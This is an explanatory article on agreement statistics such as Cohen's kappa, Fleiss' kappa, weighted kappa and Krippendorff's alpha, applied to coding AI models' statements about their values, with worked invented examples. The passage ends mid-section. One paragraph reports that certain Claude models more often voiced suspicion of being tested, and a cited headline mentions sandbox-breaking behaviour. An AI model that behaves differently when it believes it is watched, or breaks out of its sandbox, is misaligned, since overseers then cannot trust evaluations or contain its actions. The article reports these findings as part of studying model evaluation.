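# Inter-rater agreement statistics for auditors who code AI systems' statements about their values

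## What are auditors judging when they code an AI system's statements about its values?

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who judge the same material separately reach the same judgement. Researchers measure it when results are based on someone's interpretation, for example when two doctors examine the same X-ray or two sociologists sort the same interview transcripts into themes. If the two often disagree, the results depend partly on who made the judgements.

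The problem now arises for artificial intelligence too, because developers have begun to interview their own systems. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude, will answer questions about what it values, what it wants and how it regards its own treatment. Such an answer is a value statement, or self-report. To compare a thousand of these answers, someone has to assign them categories or scores. The person or model that does this is an auditor, though much of the literature uses "coder" or "rater".

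Auditors judge only what a statement means. They could agree perfectly on the meaning of Claude's answers without settling whether Claude in fact values honesty, or values anything.

### The interviews with Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a large exercise of this kind. Anthropic published the card, a report on testing, in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. The interviews used the Mythos version and were part of the card's model welfare assessment, which covers whether the model might have interests that matter morally and, if so, how it fares.

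An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, conducted the interviews. It began each conversation from one of 41 seed questions in 14 categories, including consciousness, autonomy and deprecation (the retirement of a model from service). Anthropic ran around 25 interviews per seed question, or roughly 1,000 in all. The interviewer had instructions to vary its style, persona and follow-up questions, and it sometimes changed language as well.

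Some results needed almost no interpretation because auditors only had to copy down ratings the model gave itself. When a question touched on a potentially negative side of its situation, Mythos 5.1 had to rate its overall sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). The mean rating was 4.41, between neutral (4) and mildly positive (5).

Anthropic extracted the distinct claims from every interview, grouped similar claims across models, and compared how often each model made them. Grouping the claims required judging whether differently worded passages made the same point, and Anthropic does not identify who or what made that judgment. It also reports how often Mythos 5.1 hedged. In 93.9% of responses, the model acknowledged that it might be answering positively only because Anthropic had trained it to. In 89.8%, it said its own reports were unreliable because it lacks strong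 introspection, and in 66.6%, it said it was uncertain whether it has conscious experience.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, with a new card. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card's welfare assessment "contained few surprises". The September figures are for the 5.1 model, and they are still a good example of what an audit publishes.

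### From an answer to a percentage

Suppose an interviewer asks a model whether it cares about honesty, and the model replies, "I was trained to value honesty, and I endorse it." Auditors have to make several decisions about this reply before it can be counted in a percentage, and they can disagree on most of them.

The auditor needs a unit, the piece of text that receives one judgement. It may be a sentence, an answer or a whole interview, and the choice can change the result a good deal. If ten interviews have five answers each and a certain hedge appears in 20 of the 50 answers, the rate by answer is 40%. The rate by interview is 100% if every interview contains the hedge in two answers, but still 40% if four interviews contain it in all five answers and the other six never do. The Mythos figures are ambiguous in this way. Anthropic gives the hedges as shares of "responses", while the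 caption to its chart of shared claims defines a claim's rate as a share of interviews. A reader cannot be certain whether 93.9% refers to single answers or to whole conversations, and a second team trying to reproduce it would have to guess.

A codebook defines the codes, or categories, that auditors can assign and gives the rules for using them. In this example, the codebook has two codes, "endorses the value" and "attributes the answer to training". The second applies when the model links what it says to how Anthropic trained it. An auditor may assign both codes to one answer.

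One careful auditor assigns only the endorsement code. This auditor reads the first clause as the history of the value, much as a person might mention a strict upbringing, and the second as the speaker's position. On this reading, the training code is meant to catch doubt, and the sentence expresses none. Another equally careful auditor assigns both codes, because the first few words link the value to training and the definition requires nothing more. The word "it" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to honesty or to having received such training. If a codebook had separate codes for approval of a value and approval of the training behind it, auditors would have to choose between them with very little in the sentence to guide them.

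A stricter definition of the training code would help. If the code applied only when the model gives its training as a reason to distrust the answer, neither auditor would apply it here. They might then disagree about a reply such as "I endorse honesty, though I would expect to say so either way", which expresses the doubt without mentioning training. The most frequent hedge Anthropic reports raises the same issue, because it is a suspicion about the answer, which is more than a mention of training, but the interview section of the card gives no rule for telling the two apart.

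Once the auditors have coded every unit, their codes are counted. The table gives invented results for two pairs of auditors who judged whether the training code applies to each of the same 100 answers.

| | Both apply the code | Only the first auditor does | Only the second auditor does | Neither does | Observed agreement | Rate found by first auditor | Rate found by second auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
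| Pair A | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 75% | 65% |
| Pair B | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 70% | 70% |

Observed agreement is the share of units on which the auditors gave the same code. For Pair A it is (60 + 20) / 100, or 80%. The last two columns contain the marginals, which record how often each auditor used the code. Pair A's marginals differ by ten percentage points. Any steady difference in how freely auditors use a code is called auditor bias, whether or not either auditor is at fault. Prevalence is the share of units to which the code applies. It can be estimated only through the auditors' coding, so an audit uses the marginals, and for Pair A it could reasonably publish any figure from 65% to 75%.

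Pair B is more instructive. Each of its auditors would have published 70%, so a reader of both reports would think they agreed, but they disagree about 40 of the 100 answers. The totals match only because the disagreements run equally in both directions. This may matter little to someone who wants only the total, but it undermines any finding about which answers contained the hedge, such as a finding that questions about deprecation elicit it more than questions about autonomy.

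Very common codes have the opposite problem, because agreement on them can look better than it is. If two auditors each find a hedge in 93.9% of answers, they must agree on at least 87.8% of the answers, even if they never agree that an answer lacks one. This is part of why Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can be near zero when auditors agree on almost everything.

### What the consistency figures measure

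Two numbers in the card could be mistaken for measures of agreement between auditors. For one, Anthropic had a language model read groups of interviews on a topic and rate how consistent Mythos 5.1's positions were across them. The average was 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means "essentially the same position". Because a single judge compared many answers, this score doesn't measure agreement between auditors, which requires at least two judges to rate the same answer.

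The other number comes from interviews in which Anthropic prompted some interviewers to steer the model towards positive answers and others to steer it towards negative ones. The model's self-ratings differed between the two groups of interviews by 0.69 of a point on average, compared with 0.85 for Mythos 5 and 0.58 for Claude Opus 5. Because the model rated itself, this comparison does not depend on an auditor's interpretation.

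Both figures therefore measure the stability of the model's answers, which doesn't determine whether auditors agree on how to code them. If a model gave the honesty reply word for word in 25 interviews, its answers would be perfectly stable, but two auditors could still disagree about the coding every time. Auditors can also agree about unstable answers. A model that answered a flat yes in half its interviews and a flat no in the rest would get a poor consistency score, though its auditors would have no reason to code any answer differently from each other.

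The judge's ratings are also interpretations, and another judge might have given the same groups of interviews a 6 or a 9. The same is true of the card's figures on Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. A model judge graded open-ended answers about the constitution for overall endorsement, and Mythos 5.1 scored 8.2 out of 10 while Mythos 5 scored 8.0. The gap of 0.2 may be real if the judge was equally lenient with both models, because the leniency would cancel. But the gap is hardly worth discussing if a second reading of the same answers would shift either score by half a point, and only a second reading could show whether it would.

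The interview section of the card gives no figure for agreement between auditors, and neither do the neighbouring sections on the model's preferences and its view of the constitution. Anthropic does report "rank agreements" of 0.93 and 0.92, but these measure how similarly different models prioritise changes to their own circumstances. The missing figure doesn't show that the coding was poor. A statement of uncertainty about consciousness is probably easy to recognise, and auditors might well agree on it nearly every time. The suspicion about training looks harder to code, for the reasons the honesty reply illustrates.

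### Four sources of variation

If a second team interviewed the same model and found the training hedge in 80% of responses, where Anthropic found it in 93.9%, the model's sampling could account for some of the difference. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different wording and occasionally a different position. A team can estimate this effect by repeating a question verbatim and keeping everything else the same.

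The interviewer could also affect what an AI system says about its values. Surveys of people offer a parallel. The Irish Times' *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026) describes the UK's Skills and Employment Survey, which has long relied on face-to-face interviews and added an online version in 2024. That year, 14% of respondents said in person that they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% online. Francis Green, who works on the survey, attributes such differences to "social esteem bias", a tendency to sound more positive in front of another person. The nine-point gap is three times the change in the face-to-face figure since 2012, when it was 17%. An interviewer can also affect how much text there is to code. Nesta, a British innovation agency, found that people sceptical of AI gave its automated interviewers short answers, while people speaking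 in a language other than English said far more than they had face to face.

The auditor is a separate source, which a team isolates by giving two auditors the same transcripts and codebook and having them work without conferring. The remaining source is the codebook, which a team can isolate by having one auditor code the same transcripts under two sets of definitions. The auditor who assigned both codes to the honesty reply would drop one under the stricter definition without changing their mind about what the sentence means.

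Anthropic's repeated interviews mix the first two sources. Each rerun involved fresh sampling, a new persona and new follow-up questions, so nobody can divide the 7.53 between the two sources. The leading interviews show the interviewer's slant more clearly. The published results include no data that would show the effect of the auditor or the codebook.

Inter-rater agreement statistics measure differences between auditors, but those differences don't come only from the auditors. A vague codebook also lowers agreement because it leaves more to each auditor's discretion. When two auditors agree poorly, researchers should perhaps check the codebook's definitions first, since these are easier to fix than the auditors' judgment.

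### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeated judgements match, and validity is whether they measure what they are meant to measure. Two auditors who both applied the loose training code to the honesty reply would be perfectly reliable on that reply. But if the audit reported the code's rate as the share of answers in which the model doubts itself, the figure would be too high, and the auditors' agreement would not reveal the error.

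Whether a statement is true of the model is another question. In the Mythos interviews it is unusually easy to confuse with the others, because the most common hedges are about whether the model's self-reports are accurate. When the model calls these reports "unreliable", the doubt in measurement terms is about validity, meaning whether they capture the model's internal states. The reports themselves match fairly well from one interview to the next. Auditors can agree that an answer expresses this doubt without knowing whether the doubt is justified.

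Anthropic and Mythos 5.1 interpret the hedge about training differently. Anthropic does not think it arises from advanced self-awareness, and suggests that discussions of the subject in the training data may be responsible. In three longer interviews, researchers showed Mythos 5.1 a draft of the welfare assessment, and each time it objected to the claim that its worry about shaped self-reports was not evidence of shaping. In the later card for Claude Opus 5.5, quoted in thezvi's *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, Anthropic concedes that many of its conclusions rest on self-reports that recent Claude models "say they do not fully trust".

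A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also affect every answer it gives in an interview without changing the agreement between auditors. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

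## How does Cohen's kappa measure agreement between two auditors?

Pair B, the invented auditors who each found the training code in 70 of 100 answers, agreed on 60 of the answers. If each had assigned 70 yeses at random, without reading the answers, they would both have said yes to about 49 (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and both said no to about 9 (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). That is agreement on about 58 answers, only two fewer than they reached by reading them.

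Observed agreement is hard to interpret because the amount of agreement expected from guessing differs from study to study. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a panel judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate, and pairs of members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. Two members who answered "appropriate" at random half the time would agree on 50% of cases, but if they answered that way 80% of the time, they would agree on 68%, more than the lowest pair did. Without knowing how often the panel said "appropriate", a reader can't tell whether 60% is better than guessing.

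The number of codes also affects how often auditors agree by chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people who guess evenly among the codes will agree half the time with two codes but only a third of the time with three. A team could therefore raise its observed agreement by merging two codes, without anyone reading more carefully.

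Many evaluations of AI systems still report only raw agreement or no agreement figure. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may not hold across the field.

### The formula and Cohen's model of chance

The usual remedy is to measure how far the auditors got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

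kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Several coefficients have this form. They use the same observed agreement but differ in how they calculate expected agreement, which requires a model of what the auditors would do by chance. In Jacob Cohen's model, published in 1960, each auditor keeps their own marginals. An auditor who said yes to half the answers still says yes to half of them, but chooses which half at random.

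Cohen's kappa applies when the same two auditors code every unit separately and give each unit exactly one code. If an answer can be coded as both "endorses the value" and "attributes the answer to training", it doesn't meet the one-code condition. The simplest solution is to treat each code as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate a kappa for each.

In this invented example, auditors A and B both decided whether the code "states a value as its own" applied to each of 100 answers.

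| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A says no | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The auditors agree on 40 + 45 = 85 of the 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.85. Auditor A said yes to 50% of the answers and auditor B to 45%. By chance they would both say yes to 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the answers and both say no to 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, so expected agreement is 0.225 + 0.275 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

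If we wrote B's 100 codes on cards, shuffled them and dealt one to each answer, B's totals would stay at 45 and 55, but the codes would be unrelated to the text. The expected figure is the average number of agreements between A and B over many such shuffles, which is 50.

Kappa is 1 when the auditors agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as the shuffled cards do. It is negative when they agree less often than that, which can happen if they understood a code in opposite ways. The same calculation gives 0.53 for Pair A, who agreed on 80 answers about the training code, and only 0.05 for Pair B.

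### What 0.70 means

Shuffled codes would agree on 50 of the 100 answers. The auditors agreed on 85, which is 35 more out of a possible 50, or 70%. Counting disagreements gives the same figure. The auditors disagreed on 15 answers, 70% fewer than the 50 expected by chance.

A kappa of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the codes are correct. The table contains only the two auditors' codes for each answer, so kappa would still be 0.70 if the auditors were wrong about all 40 answers they both coded yes.

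The table doesn't record which agreements happened by chance, or whether any did, so it can't show that the auditors "really" agreed on 70% of the answers and agreed by chance on the rest. Cohen's own wording encourages that reading. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a critical handbook chapter, quotes his description of kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration".

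The auditors could have agreed on 85 of these 100 answers in two very different ways. In the first, both recognise the right code in 70 answers and each tosses a coin for the other 30, matching on about 15 of them. In the second, both read every answer carefully and never guess, but they interpret a certain phrase differently and so disagree on the 15 answers that contain it. Kappa is about 0.70 in both cases. An expected agreement of 0.50 does not mean that 50 of the agreements were lucky, since about 15 were in the first case and none were in the second.

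AgreeStat takes the objection further, arguing that multiplying the marginals gives a probability of agreement only if the two sets of codes are independent, meaning that knowing one auditor's code doesn't help predict the other's. Auditors with any competence who have read the same answers will not produce independent codes. This is a good reason not to call 0.50 the amount of agreement due to luck. The objection is weaker against kappa as a comparison with a baseline, and the interpretation in terms of disagreements needs only that comparison.

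The marginals also limit how high kappa can go. Because A said yes to five more answers than B, they had to disagree on at least five. Their highest possible agreement was therefore 0.95, and their highest possible kappa was (0.95 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.90. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, suggest reporting this maximum beside kappa. In the example, five of the 15 disagreements follow from A using the code more often. The other ten are evenly split, with each auditor alone saying yes to five.

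### How precise the figure is

Another 100 answers from the same model would give a somewhat different kappa, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. Cohen's original formula divides the standard error of observed agreement, √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.0357, by 1 − 0.50 to get 0.0714.

Cohen later acknowledged in print that that formula was wrong. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) explained in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* that its derivation combined contradictory assumptions, since it held the marginals fixed while letting the cells of the table vary freely. Their replacement fixes only the number of units. It adds a term for the cells where the auditors agree and a term for the cells where they disagree, then subtracts a third term. In the example, this gives 0.1039 + 0.0033 − 0.0756 = 0.0316. Dividing by 100 × (1 − 0.50)⁴, or 6.25,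 gives a variance of 0.00505. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.0711.

The correction makes little difference here, but it cut the variance by about a quarter in a 200-case illustration by Fleiss and colleagues. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa, so for the 100 answers it runs from 0.56 to 0.84.

That is a wide range for a fairly typical amount of coding. With 400 answers in the same proportions, it would narrow to between 0.63 and 0.77. With 20 answers, it would run from 0.39 to 1.01, although kappa cannot exceed 1. Kowalska and colleagues had the same problem when two examiners graded the right eyes of 58 dogs, which gave a kappa of 0.91 with an interval from 0.66 to 1.17. They advise readers to interpret such limits only within kappa's possible range.

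The confidence interval for kappa accounts only for the choice of answers sampled, so two new auditors using the same codebook could easily get a kappa outside it.

The interval also assumes that the answers are independent. Kowalska and colleagues warn against counting both eyes of a dog as two independent cases, because the eyes resemble each other and the interval comes out too narrow. Answers from one interview are also likely to resemble each other, since they share an interviewer, a persona and often a line of argument. If the 100 answers came from ten interviews, a correct interval would probably be wider than 0.56 to 0.84. A team could allow for this by resampling whole interviews when it estimates the interval.

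### Scott's pi and the question of whose chance

Scott's pi is five years older than Cohen's kappa and has the same formula, but it calculates expected agreement from the two auditors' pooled rates instead of their separate rates. In the example, the two auditors said yes 95 times in 200 judgements, a rate of 0.475. Expected agreement is 0.475² + 0.525² = 0.50125, so pi is 0.699, compared with 0.700 for kappa.

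The two figures are close because A and B used the code about equally often. If A had instead said yes to 80 answers and B to 40, all among A's 80, they would have agreed on 60 answers. Kappa would be 0.29, with an expected agreement of 0.44, and pi would be 0.17, with an expected agreement of 0.52. Pi is never higher than kappa, and the two are equal only when the auditors' marginals are identical.

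Cohen objected that pooling assumes all auditors are equally likely to use a code. AgreeStat replies that Scott did not explicitly assume this and was interested in how often either auditor used each category. Critics of kappa complain that it gives auditors a higher score for having different marginals, as it seems to in the example with 80 and 40.

Artstein and Poesio think much of this dispute rests on the mistaken belief that pi requires auditors to have similar marginals. Pi compares the auditors' agreement with what would be expected if arbitrary auditors drew codes at random from the pooled distribution, whereas kappa compares it with what would be expected if the same two auditors guessed at their own usual rates. The choice should depend on which comparison a study needs.

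For an audit of value statements, the comparison with arbitrary auditors is often more useful, because the codebook is supposed to work for other people. If auditor A finds a value stated twice as often as auditor B does, the codebook or the training has failed, but kappa counts part of the resulting disagreement as expected by chance. Many published figures are still kappas. Di Eugenio and Glass found that the choice of coefficient could put a result on either side of an accepted threshold and, as Artstein and Poesio note, recommended reporting both.

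### Several auditors: Fleiss' kappa

When three or more auditors code a unit, two may agree while a third differs. Fleiss, in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, therefore measured agreement on a unit as the share of all pairs of auditors who gave it the same code.

Suppose a third auditor joins A and B and codes the same 100 answers. All three say yes to 36 answers, two say yes to 13, one says yes to 11, and none says yes to the other 40. The 76 unanimous answers each score 1. The other 24 each score 1/3, because only one of the three pairs of auditors agrees. Observed agreement is (76 + 24/3) / 100 = 0.84.

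Fleiss calculated expected agreement by pooling every judgement. The auditors said yes 145 times out of 300, a rate of 0.483, so expected agreement is 0.483² + 0.517², or about 0.501. Fleiss' kappa is (0.84 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.68.

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, because it pools the auditors' marginals. If the third auditor drops out, Fleiss' formula gives 0.699 for A and B, which is Scott's figure and not Cohen's. Fleiss pooled the marginals because his method is for studies in which every answer gets the same number of judgements, but different auditors may judge different answers. A table for such a study lists how many auditors chose each code for each answer and leaves out who they were, so each auditor's marginals can't be calculated.

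Fleiss nevertheless described the coefficient as a generalisation of kappa, and the label has confused people ever since. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, James (2026) introduces it as a generalisation of Cohen's kappa, then in the same passage calls it equivalent to Scott's pi. Conger's kappa is the extension that keeps each auditor's own marginals. It averages both observed and expected agreement over all pairs of auditors (*Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves*, 2020). If the third auditor in the example said yes to 50 answers, Conger's kappa would also be 0.68.

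The kappa statistics can give different values, but it matters more that they suit different audit designs. Caban argues that Cohen's kappa is invalid when auditors rotate, because its correction assumes two fixed people, and that much annotation by crowd workers or pools of model judges uses rotating raters. An audit that sends each answer to any three of ten auditors can use Fleiss' kappa, but not Cohen's or Conger's. If a report says only "kappa", readers can't check whether the statistic suits the design.

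### Weighted kappa for ordered codes

Some codes have an order. If auditors code whether a model rejects, qualifies or endorses a value, mistaking "qualifies" for "endorses" is a smaller error than mistaking "rejects" for "endorses", but ordinary kappa gives both errors equal weight.

In this invented example, two auditors agree on 70 of 100 answers and never disagree by more than one step.

| | Second auditor: rejects | Second auditor: qualifies | Second auditor: endorses | Total |
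|---|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor: rejects | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| First auditor: qualifies | 5 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| First auditor: endorses | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

Expected agreement is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.36, so unweighted kappa is 0.53. In *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, Warrens (2014) describes overall kappa as a weighted average of the kappas for each code against all the others, and recommends reporting the per-code kappas separately when a researcher wants to understand the disagreements. Here they are 0.69 for "rejects", 0.58 for "endorses" and 0.38 for "qualifies", so the definition of "qualifies" seems to need the most work.

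Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, provided for partial credit. Each possible pair of codes gets a weight for how serious the disagreement is, and

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

With linear weights, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between codes. On a three-step scale, a disagreement between neighbouring codes counts as 0.5 and one between opposite ends counts as 1. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a disagreement between neighbouring codes counts as 0.25.

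The 30 disagreements in the table are all between neighbouring categories. With linear weights, the observed disagreement is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. By chance, the auditors would be one step apart on 48% of answers and two steps apart on 16%, so the expected disagreement is 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.40. Linear weighted kappa is 1 − 0.15/0.40, or 0.63. With quadratic weights, the observed disagreement is 0.075 and the expected disagreement is 0.28, so kappa rises to 0.73.

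A second pair of auditors might have the same marginals and the same 70 agreements, but ten answers that one auditor coded as "rejects" and the other as "endorses".

| | Unweighted kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 disagreements between neighbouring codes | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 20 between neighbouring codes, 10 between opposite ends | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Unweighted kappa can't distinguish these pairs, although the second has a much more worrying problem because its auditors disagreed 10 times in 100 about whether the model was for or against a value.

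In published studies, too, quadratic weights can give a higher or lower kappa than linear weights. *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation* compared patients' ratings on a five-point scale with a physical therapist's, and weighted kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns the extraction of legal reasoning, found the reverse for counts of citation reasons, with 0.91 for linear weights and 0.85 for quadratic weights. A few large discrepancies would make the quadratic value lower in this way.

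Both weighting schemes have a theoretical justification. *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* notes that kappa with quadratic weights can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation, the share of variance in scores due to differences between units. Linear weighted kappa is an average of the ordinary kappas from splitting the scale in two at each possible point. In the first example, separating "rejects" from the other two codes gives a kappa of 0.69, separating "endorses" gives 0.58, and the linear weighted kappa of 0.63 lies between them. The linear interpretation is probably easier to explain to someone reading an audit.

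Advice on which weights to use conflicts. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends linear weights for agreement studies and quadratic weights for reliability studies, though many audits would struggle to tell which kind they are. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both when some disagreements are more serious than others. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* cites a recommendation by Warrens to use linear weights if only one figure is reported, and warns against using the same scale of labels to judge results from different weighting schemes.

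Either scheme also places "qualifies" exactly halfway between "rejects" and "endorses", which may be wrong. A model's statement that it values honesty except where honesty would cause serious harm is surely closer to endorsement. Cohen's method allows unequal weights, so a team could count a disagreement between "qualifies" and "endorses" as 0.2 and one between "rejects" and "qualifies" as 0.8. But the team should settle the weights before anyone sees the codes, because the choice between standard schemes alone changes kappa by a tenth in the first example.

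## How does Krippendorff's alpha handle several auditors, missing codes and ordered categories?

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and Fleiss' kappa works with any number of auditors. An audit may need both at once. It may also have gaps, because an auditor ran out of time or a model judge returned no usable score. Krippendorff's alpha deals with all of this in one formula. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as news articles, and it starts from disagreement:

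alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two codes that different auditors gave to the same answer. Expected disagreement is the average distance between two codes picked at random from all the codes in the study. Alpha is 1 if the auditors never disagree. It is 0 if two codes for the same answer differ as much, on average, as two codes picked at random, and negative if they differ more.

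### Counting pairs when scores are missing

In this invented example, three auditors score how strongly a model endorses a value, from 1 (rejects it) to 5 (endorses it fully). A dash marks a missing score.

| | First auditor | Second auditor | Third auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Answer 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Answer 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer 4 | – | 3 | 4 |
| Answer 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
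| Answer 6 | 4 | – | – |

A score is pairable if at least one other auditor scored the same answer. Answer 6 has only one score, a 4, so that score drops out and 13 pairable scores remain.

The next step is to build a coincidence matrix, which tabulates the pairs of scores within each answer. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) enters every pair twice, once in each order, and divides each entry by one less than the number of scores the answer received. Answer 1 has six ordered pairs: two of 4 with 4, two of 4 with 5 and two of 5 with 4. Each counts as a half, so the answer adds 3 to the matrix, one for each of its scores. Answer 4 has only two scores, so its two ordered pairs count in full. Without the division, an answer with three scores would have three times the weight of an answer with two.

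| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 13 |

The matches are on the diagonal, and the off-diagonal cells add up to 6. If we treat the scores as unordered codes, every mismatch has a distance of 1, so observed disagreement is 6/13, or 0.46.

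Expected disagreement is the chance that two of the 13 scores, drawn at random without replacement, differ. There are 13 × 12 = 156 possible ordered pairs. Both scores are 2 in 4 × 3 = 12 of them, 4 in 6 and 5 in 12, which leaves 126 pairs with different scores. Expected disagreement is therefore 126/156, or 0.81, and alpha is 1 − 0.46/0.81 = 0.43.

Alpha corrects for small samples by drawing the second score from the remaining 12 rather than from all 13. Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa in effect put the first score back, so that it can pair with itself. That would lower expected disagreement here to 126/169, or 0.75, and the coefficient to 0.38. Menzner and Leidner (2026) show in *Multi-Label Agreement* that, for complete data, the two versions of expected disagreement differ only by the factor n/(n − 1), where n is the number of codes assigned. The factor is 13/12 in this example and hardly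 matters in a study with hundreds of codes.

The calculation doesn't depend on which auditor gave a score, so it also suits an audit that sends each answer to a few auditors from a larger pool. But it doesn't account for why a code is missing. If the second auditor had found answer 4 too unclear to score and left it blank, that answer and the disagreement over it would drop out of the calculation, and alpha would rise from 0.43 to 0.52. If auditors tend to skip difficult answers, alpha will be too high for the audit as a whole. A codebook can reduce this problem by including a code for "unclear".

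### Why the same scores give 0.43 or 0.89

The calculation that gave 0.43 counts a 4 and a 5 as being just as different as a 1 and a 5. Alpha's distance function determines how much each mismatch counts, and a team can choose a function that fits its scale. The nominal distance, for unordered codes, is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch. The interval distance, for scales with equal steps, is the square of the difference, so scores one point apart have a distance of 1 and scores four points apart have a distance of 16.

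Every mismatch in the example is by one point, so observed disagreement is still 0.46 with the interval distance. Expected disagreement rises to 4.18, the average squared difference over the 156 draws (652/156), because random draws often pair a 2 with a 5 or a 1 with a 4. Alpha is 1 − 0.46/4.18 = 0.89.

The auditors often choose different scores, but their scores are never far apart. Nominal alpha counts the mismatches but does not take their size into account. Swapping the 5 for answer 1 with the 1 for answer 5 would give answer 1 the scores 4, 4 and 1, and answer 5 the scores 5, 2 and 2. Nominal alpha would stay at 0.43 because the number of mismatches and the pool of scores would not change, but interval alpha would fall from 0.89 to 0.30.

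The ordinal distance is for codes that have an order but not necessarily equal steps. To find the distance between two scores, Krippendorff counts the scores in the pool that lie between them, adds half of those equal to either one, and squares the total. The distance from 1 to 2 is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, or 6.25 when squared. The distance from 4 to 5 is larger, at 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, or 12.25 when squared, because the auditors used those scores more often. Ordinal alpha for the example is 0.88.

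Published data have similar gaps. Krippendorff uses a small dataset in which four observers assigned five codes to 12 units, with some codes missing. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) had five observers read 40 newspaper articles about a political race and rate how each portrayed the challenger's chances, from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner).

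| | Nominal alpha | Ordinal alpha | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented endorsement scores | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Krippendorff's 12 units | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Most disagreements about the newspaper articles were one step apart, and Hayes and Krippendorff take the higher ordinal alpha as a sign that the observers treated the ratings as ordered. *Rating Roulette*, a 2025 paper by Haldar and Hockenmaier, suggests that ordinal distances often make alpha smaller because they increase observed disagreement. But they also increase expected disagreement, and by more in all three rows of the table.

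An alpha of 0.76 is therefore not usable unless the study names the distance function. The newspaper observers' work gives 0.76 or 0.48 depending on the distance, and readers who weren't told the distance couldn't tell which figure to compare with another study. Haldar and Hockenmaier, who measured how consistently language models repeat their own judgements, did name the distance for each dataset. They used the nominal distance for labelling summaries as consistent or inconsistent with a source. They used the ordinal distance for ratings from 1 to 5 and for choices between two chatbots, since "tie" lies between preferring one and preferring the other.

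Even the word "ordinal" can be ambiguous. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, a guide to the software package of the same name, lists an ordinal distance that treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart, just as the interval distance does. On Krippendorff's 12 units, this version would give an alpha of 0.85, while Krippendorff's own ordinal distance gives 0.82. An audit should probably publish the formula it used, or at least the software and the setting.

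The ordinal distance seems safer for endorsement scores, since nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. When answers carry several codes, alpha can also be computed with a distance between sets of codes.

### Two auditors, two codes and no gaps

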